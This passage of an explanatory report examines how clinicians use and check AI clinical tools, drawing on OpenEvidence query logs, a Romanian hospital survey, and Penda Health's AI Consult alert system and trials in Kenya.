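OpenEvidence's logs are a far larger record of how clinicians use cited answers than any experiment. Vishal Patel, Anupam Jena and colleagues analysed them in a study that *JAMA* published in October. The study covered 271 million queries from 952,008 clinicians between January 2024 and June 2026, according to TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* Over that period, the number of US clinicians using OpenEvidence each month rose from 355 to 703,265, and the average user's monthly queries rose from 18 to 39.5, which implies about 28 million queries in June 2026.

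### Who asks, and about what

The heaviest users are early in their careers. Clinicians with less than ten years in practice sent 43.4 queries a month, compared with 29.9 for those with 20 years or more. Residents and fellows, who are still in training, sent 27.2% of physicians' queries. This could be a problem for oversight, because the least experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment were the most likely to follow a wrong suggestion. But residents work under supervision, so a senior physician may catch an error they miss.

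Physicians also often ask about subjects outside their specialty. Arab48's *دراسة أميركية تكشف اتساع استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي بين الأطباء* (2026) reports that the share of such questions ranged from 35% among cancer and blood specialists to 88% among emergency physicians. Errors are harder to spot outside one's own field, but these figures probably overstate how often physicians ask about unfamiliar subjects. Emergency physicians often treat heart attacks and strokes, and a classification by topic would count questions about them as cardiology and neurology. Cancer and blood specialists, who used the tool most, asked mainly about their own field.

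The researchers classified 38.8 million of the queries by purpose. Treatment and management accounted for 33.1% of physicians' questions, and diagnosis for 13.9%. Physicians mostly searched for studies and guidelines within their specialty, and for information about diseases and medicines outside it. A physician looking for a study will probably open it, but one who needs a dose may read only the answer, so physicians may check sources less often outside their specialty, where they know less.

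Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence. The company supplied the data, with identifying details removed, but did not fund the study. The journal is also tied to the company through a content agreement that the JAMA Network signed with OpenEvidence last year, according to the American Medical Association's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*. These ties are little reason to doubt a count of queries, but they matter more when people use the count as evidence of quality.

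OpenEvidence made that argument itself in the press release that promoted physicians' choice of tools in the NOHARM study, claiming that "Physicians do not return to tools that fail them". In the logs, the share of users who came back the following month did rise from about 70% to 90%. But physicians can only abandon a tool for its errors if they find out about them. If 2% of answers were seriously wrong, the average user would receive fewer than one such answer a month. The physician might not learn of the error if the patient recovered anyway, or if a pharmacist corrected the dose without telling anyone where it came from.

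The tool is also free to clinicians and makes money from advertising, so they may return to it simply because it saves them a few minutes. Avvenire's *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence* (2026) objects that the company's founder equates use with trust, and so treats the tool's spread as proof of its quality.

Logs can make accuracy tests more realistic by supplying the questions. For the Real-POCQi comparison mentioned earlier, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, used 620 logged questions from physicians in 30 specialties. This avoids a weakness of the Wisconsin review, whose researchers chose their own questions, but it still doesn't test what the physicians did with the answers.

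### How often clinicians open the sources

In the earlier model of human review, the number of answers physicians check had to be assumed. A log of clicks on citations would give an upper limit on the number checked through the cited sources, since a physician can open a paper without reading it. TechTarget's account of the *JAMA* study doesn't include this figure. Published logs of such clicks are hard to find, both for tools that answer clinical questions and for tools that summarise a patient's record with links to the original notes.

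The best substitute so far is what doctors told NBC News. NBC's reporters spoke with more than two dozen people, including doctors, hospital administrators and medical students, according to beSpacific's *Most U.S. doctors are quietly using this AI tool*. Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says* reports that most of the doctors open the sources only when an answer is unexpected. Exceptions include an emergency physician, quoted in Mint's *OpenEvidence becomes go-to AI assistant for nearly 65% of US doctors*, who usually reads the cited papers.

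Checking only unexpected answers saves time, but it relies on physicians knowing enough to be surprised by a wrong answer. Suppose a wrong answer surprises physicians 60% of the time in their own specialty and 20% outside it. If they check only the surprising answers and catch 70% of the errors they check, they will catch 42% of errors in their own specialty and 14% outside it. These numbers are hypothetical, but physicians who check this way probably do catch fewer errors outside their specialty.

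After a medical reversal, this habit also leads physicians to check correct answers and miss outdated ones. A physician who learned to give beta-blockers after every heart attack will be surprised by a correct answer that advises against them for some patients, and will open the source. The same physician will see nothing unusual in an answer that repeats the old advice, and will not check it.

Physicians often consult the tool about a decision they are already leaning toward. One doctor in the NBC report used it to confirm that a suspected spinal fracture needed a CT scan rather than an X-ray. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of 11 early evaluations, found that the tool often reinforced clinical decisions instead of changing them. When a physician's decision is wrong, a cited answer that agrees with it removes the surprise that might have led them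 to check.

Evidence on why clinicians trust cited answers is mostly anecdotal. Doctors in Mint's account praise the search for its speed and for saving time compared with older reference works. Sermo, a commercial network for physicians, quotes a general practitioner who compares OpenEvidence to a top-tier research assistant, and a psychiatrist who asks "who is preparing the database? Who is checking". Both physicians could have made these comments without comparing an answer with its source.

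### What staff report about their own checking

Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, asked hospital staff how much they check AI output. They invited 315 physicians, nurses and public health specialists at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania, and analysed 126 replies from early 2026. Of these respondents, 56 used generative AI for clinical paperwork at least once a week. Most used ChatGPT, mainly for referral letters and discharge summaries, so the survey concerns drafts rather than answers with cited sources.

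On average, the regular users estimated that they checked 70% of drafts line by line before putting them in the record. Thirty-six of the 56 (64%) had found at least one error that could have affected a patient's diagnosis, treatment, follow-up or safety.

Users with more trust in the tool's accuracy reported checking less, with a correlation of −0.31. Those who had found a serious error reported checking 74% of drafts, compared with 64% for the others. Stoiacovici and colleagues consider this consistent with people becoming more careful after a failure. It is just as plausible that checking more drafts led people to find more errors. Some of the 20 users who had never found an error may have missed one.

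As with cited answers, even careful reading won't reveal omissions. Stoiacovici and colleagues cite a comparison of 100 discharge summaries in which a language model's summaries contained more errors, mostly omissions, than physicians' summaries.

The 70% also relies on people's memory of a habit they know they ought to have, and nobody compared their answers with what they did. The figure could easily be too high, and people who ignored the survey may check less than those who answered.

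The survey is another reason not to treat use as trust. People who used these tools every week rated their trust in the tools' accuracy at only 44 out of 100 on average, and 73% of them were concerned about factual errors. They estimated that the tools saved them 26 minutes a day, which may explain their use better than trust does.

Other surveys cover use more than checking. Reshetnikov, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Validation of the ATRAI Questionnaire*, surveyed 562 physicians in Moscow who had access to chatbots in the city's medical record system. A third used language models regularly in their work, and 28% did not use them at all. Users had more favourable attitudes, but a survey at one point in time can't show whether using the models improved their attitudes or whether physicians with favourable attitudes were more likely to start. Stoiacovici and colleagues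 also cite a 2025 survey of 1,005 British general practitioners, in which one in four used generative AI and 95% of those users had received no professional training in it.

### AI Consult's coloured alerts

Unlike these surveys, a deployment at Penda Health in Kenya logged how clinicians responded to warnings. Penda runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, and most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that reviews these clinicians' work during each visit.

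Whenever a clinician finishes a field in the electronic record, such as the symptoms, the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o. The prompt includes a summary of clinical guidelines and examples of each kind of alert. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

- Green appears as a checkmark and means that the model found no problem.
- Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore.
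- Red opens a window that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing, though the clinician can leave the decision as it is.

These colours rate the clinician's decision. A red alert marks what the model classifies as a serious problem with the patient's care. It doesn't show how likely the model is to be right, so a mistaken alert looks the same as a correct one. Red in Nairobi is a warning to clinicians about their own decisions, but in Qazi and colleagues' trial of a traffic light it was a warning to physicians about the model's advice. Anyone who used both systems would have to respond to the same colour in almost opposite ways.

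WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case in which an alert helped. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought that a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. Using only the notes, the model displayed a yellow box advising her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. This prompted her to examine him again. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

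### Fewer errors in the notes

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The tool also ran silently for the other half, so the researchers knew which alerts those clinicians would have seen. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 physicians graded the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. These are the results from March onwards, after a month of getting used to it:

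| Type of error | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% (22 to 41) | 11 |
| Tests | 10% (1 to 19) | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7 to 24) | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% (7 to 18) | 14 |

The treatment figures imply that the graders found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. This is a useful improvement, but the graders still found errors in about half of the visits with the tool.

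That standard was fairly loose, since two physicians grading the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.22 to 0.29). The graders also saw only the notes, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer ones (about 600 characters by the end, compared with 490). Some of the apparent improvement, particularly in history-taking, may therefore reflect better documentation rather than better care. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study, selected the graders and took part in the analysis.

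Median visit length was also longer with the tool, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 minutes without it. An extra 3.4 minutes for each of Penda's 400,000 visits a year would add up to about 23,000 hours of clinicians' time.

### Why red alerts went unresolved

Penda tracked how many visits were "left in red", meaning the model's last review of some part of the visit still produced a red alert. At first, this happened in 35 to 40% of visits, whether or not clinicians could see the alerts.

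Some clinicians did not have a fair chance to respond to alerts. The system was slow, so an alert could arrive after the clinician had explained the treatment to the patient. Other clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicines. Penda cut the average response time to under three seconds and coached clinicians to write their notes during the visit.

Penda also appointed respected colleagues in each clinic to promote the tool, discussed real cases in training sessions, and told clinicians their left-in-red rate and how it compared with their peers'. The share of visits left in red then fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among those who didn't. The reduction in treatment errors was 13% in this period, compared with 4% in the first month, although the 4% could be due to chance. It made the changes at around the same time, so the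 study can't show which mattered most.

Many clinicians were surprised by how they ranked against their colleagues. People can be sincere but wrong about how they use a tool, so self-reports of checking may be unreliable. In an anonymous survey at the end, all 36 respondents with the tool said it improved their care, but another 21 clinicians didn't respond, and one visit in five still ended in red.

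Leaving an alert unresolved isn't always a mistake. One clinician complained of getting a red alert for prescribing an injection even after recording that the patient was vomiting everything. The graders' results show how far the colours matched the physicians' judgement:

| Final colour | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
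| Green | 21% | 34% |

The graders found no treatment error in about a third of the visits where the treatment was left in red, so some of those clinicians may have been right to overrule the model. It is more worrying that the graders found treatment errors in a third of the visits where the treatment had a green checkmark, which is meant to indicate no concern. For tests, the colour made no difference to the error rate.

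The share of visits with an initial red alert also fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw the alerts, and hardly changed among the others. Korom and colleagues interpret this as learning, but clinicians could partly have learned to write notes that the model would not flag, since Penda was scoring them on their red alerts. The measured reduction in treatment errors was larger, at 19 to 22%, when language models, rather than physicians, graded the visits, as would be expected if clinicians had partly adapted their notes to a language model.

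### From fewer errors to less harm

Better notes did not measurably change how patients felt. In follow-up calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group did not feel better, a difference that could be due to chance. About 60% of patients didn't respond to the calls.

Patients' reports are also a poor measure of whether treatment was appropriate. Among patients who received inappropriate medicines, 7.9% sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. A patient given an unnecessary antibiotic for a cold may feel well looked after, and will usually recover anyway.

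Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, seven about patients in the AI group and five about the others. Korom and colleagues found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm, but such reports can miss harm that nobody notices or connects with the visit. In three of the reports about the AI group, the tool had failed to suggest a safer alternative, including for a medicine that is unsafe in early pregnancy.

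Each group had one death. In the AI group, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the tool had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. This happened in the first month, when red alerts did not always appear, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. In the other group, a young adult with chest pain died after the silent version, which did not show its alerts to clinicians, had raised red alerts about the heart and lungs. Two cases are too few to estimate how many deaths working alerts would prevent.

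Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues designed a later trial to measure harm directly, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as death or unresolved symptoms, as judged by experts.

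According to WEMU, six Kenyan family physicians rated the diagnoses and treatment plans as better with the tool, which cost four US cents per patient. Treatment failure rates did not differ significantly. The trial began four days after the first study ended, so if it reassigned clinicians, some in the comparison group had already used AI Consult. Anything they had learned from the tool would make it look less useful.

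The trial was also too small to detect a meaningful difference. Bilal Mateen, one of its authors, told the broadcaster that this would take about 139,000 people, because treatment rarely fails in primary care. Under the sample-size formula used earlier for a trial of citations, a trial needs about 73,000 patients in each group if treatment fails for 2% of patients and the tool prevents a tenth of those failures. A trial on a hospital ward might need far fewer, because patients there are sicker and errors do more damage. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* quotes a caution that the findings may not apply in richer countries, where standards of care are already high.

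Penda could look for harm because AI Consult runs inside the medical record, which contains the alert, the clinician's response and the prescription. A log from a separate tool such as OpenEvidence normally records nothing after the answer. To find out whether a wrong cefepime dose hurt anyone, researchers would have to link the question to the order that followed and the patient's outcome, then compare outcomes with those of similar patients whose physicians hadn't used the tool.
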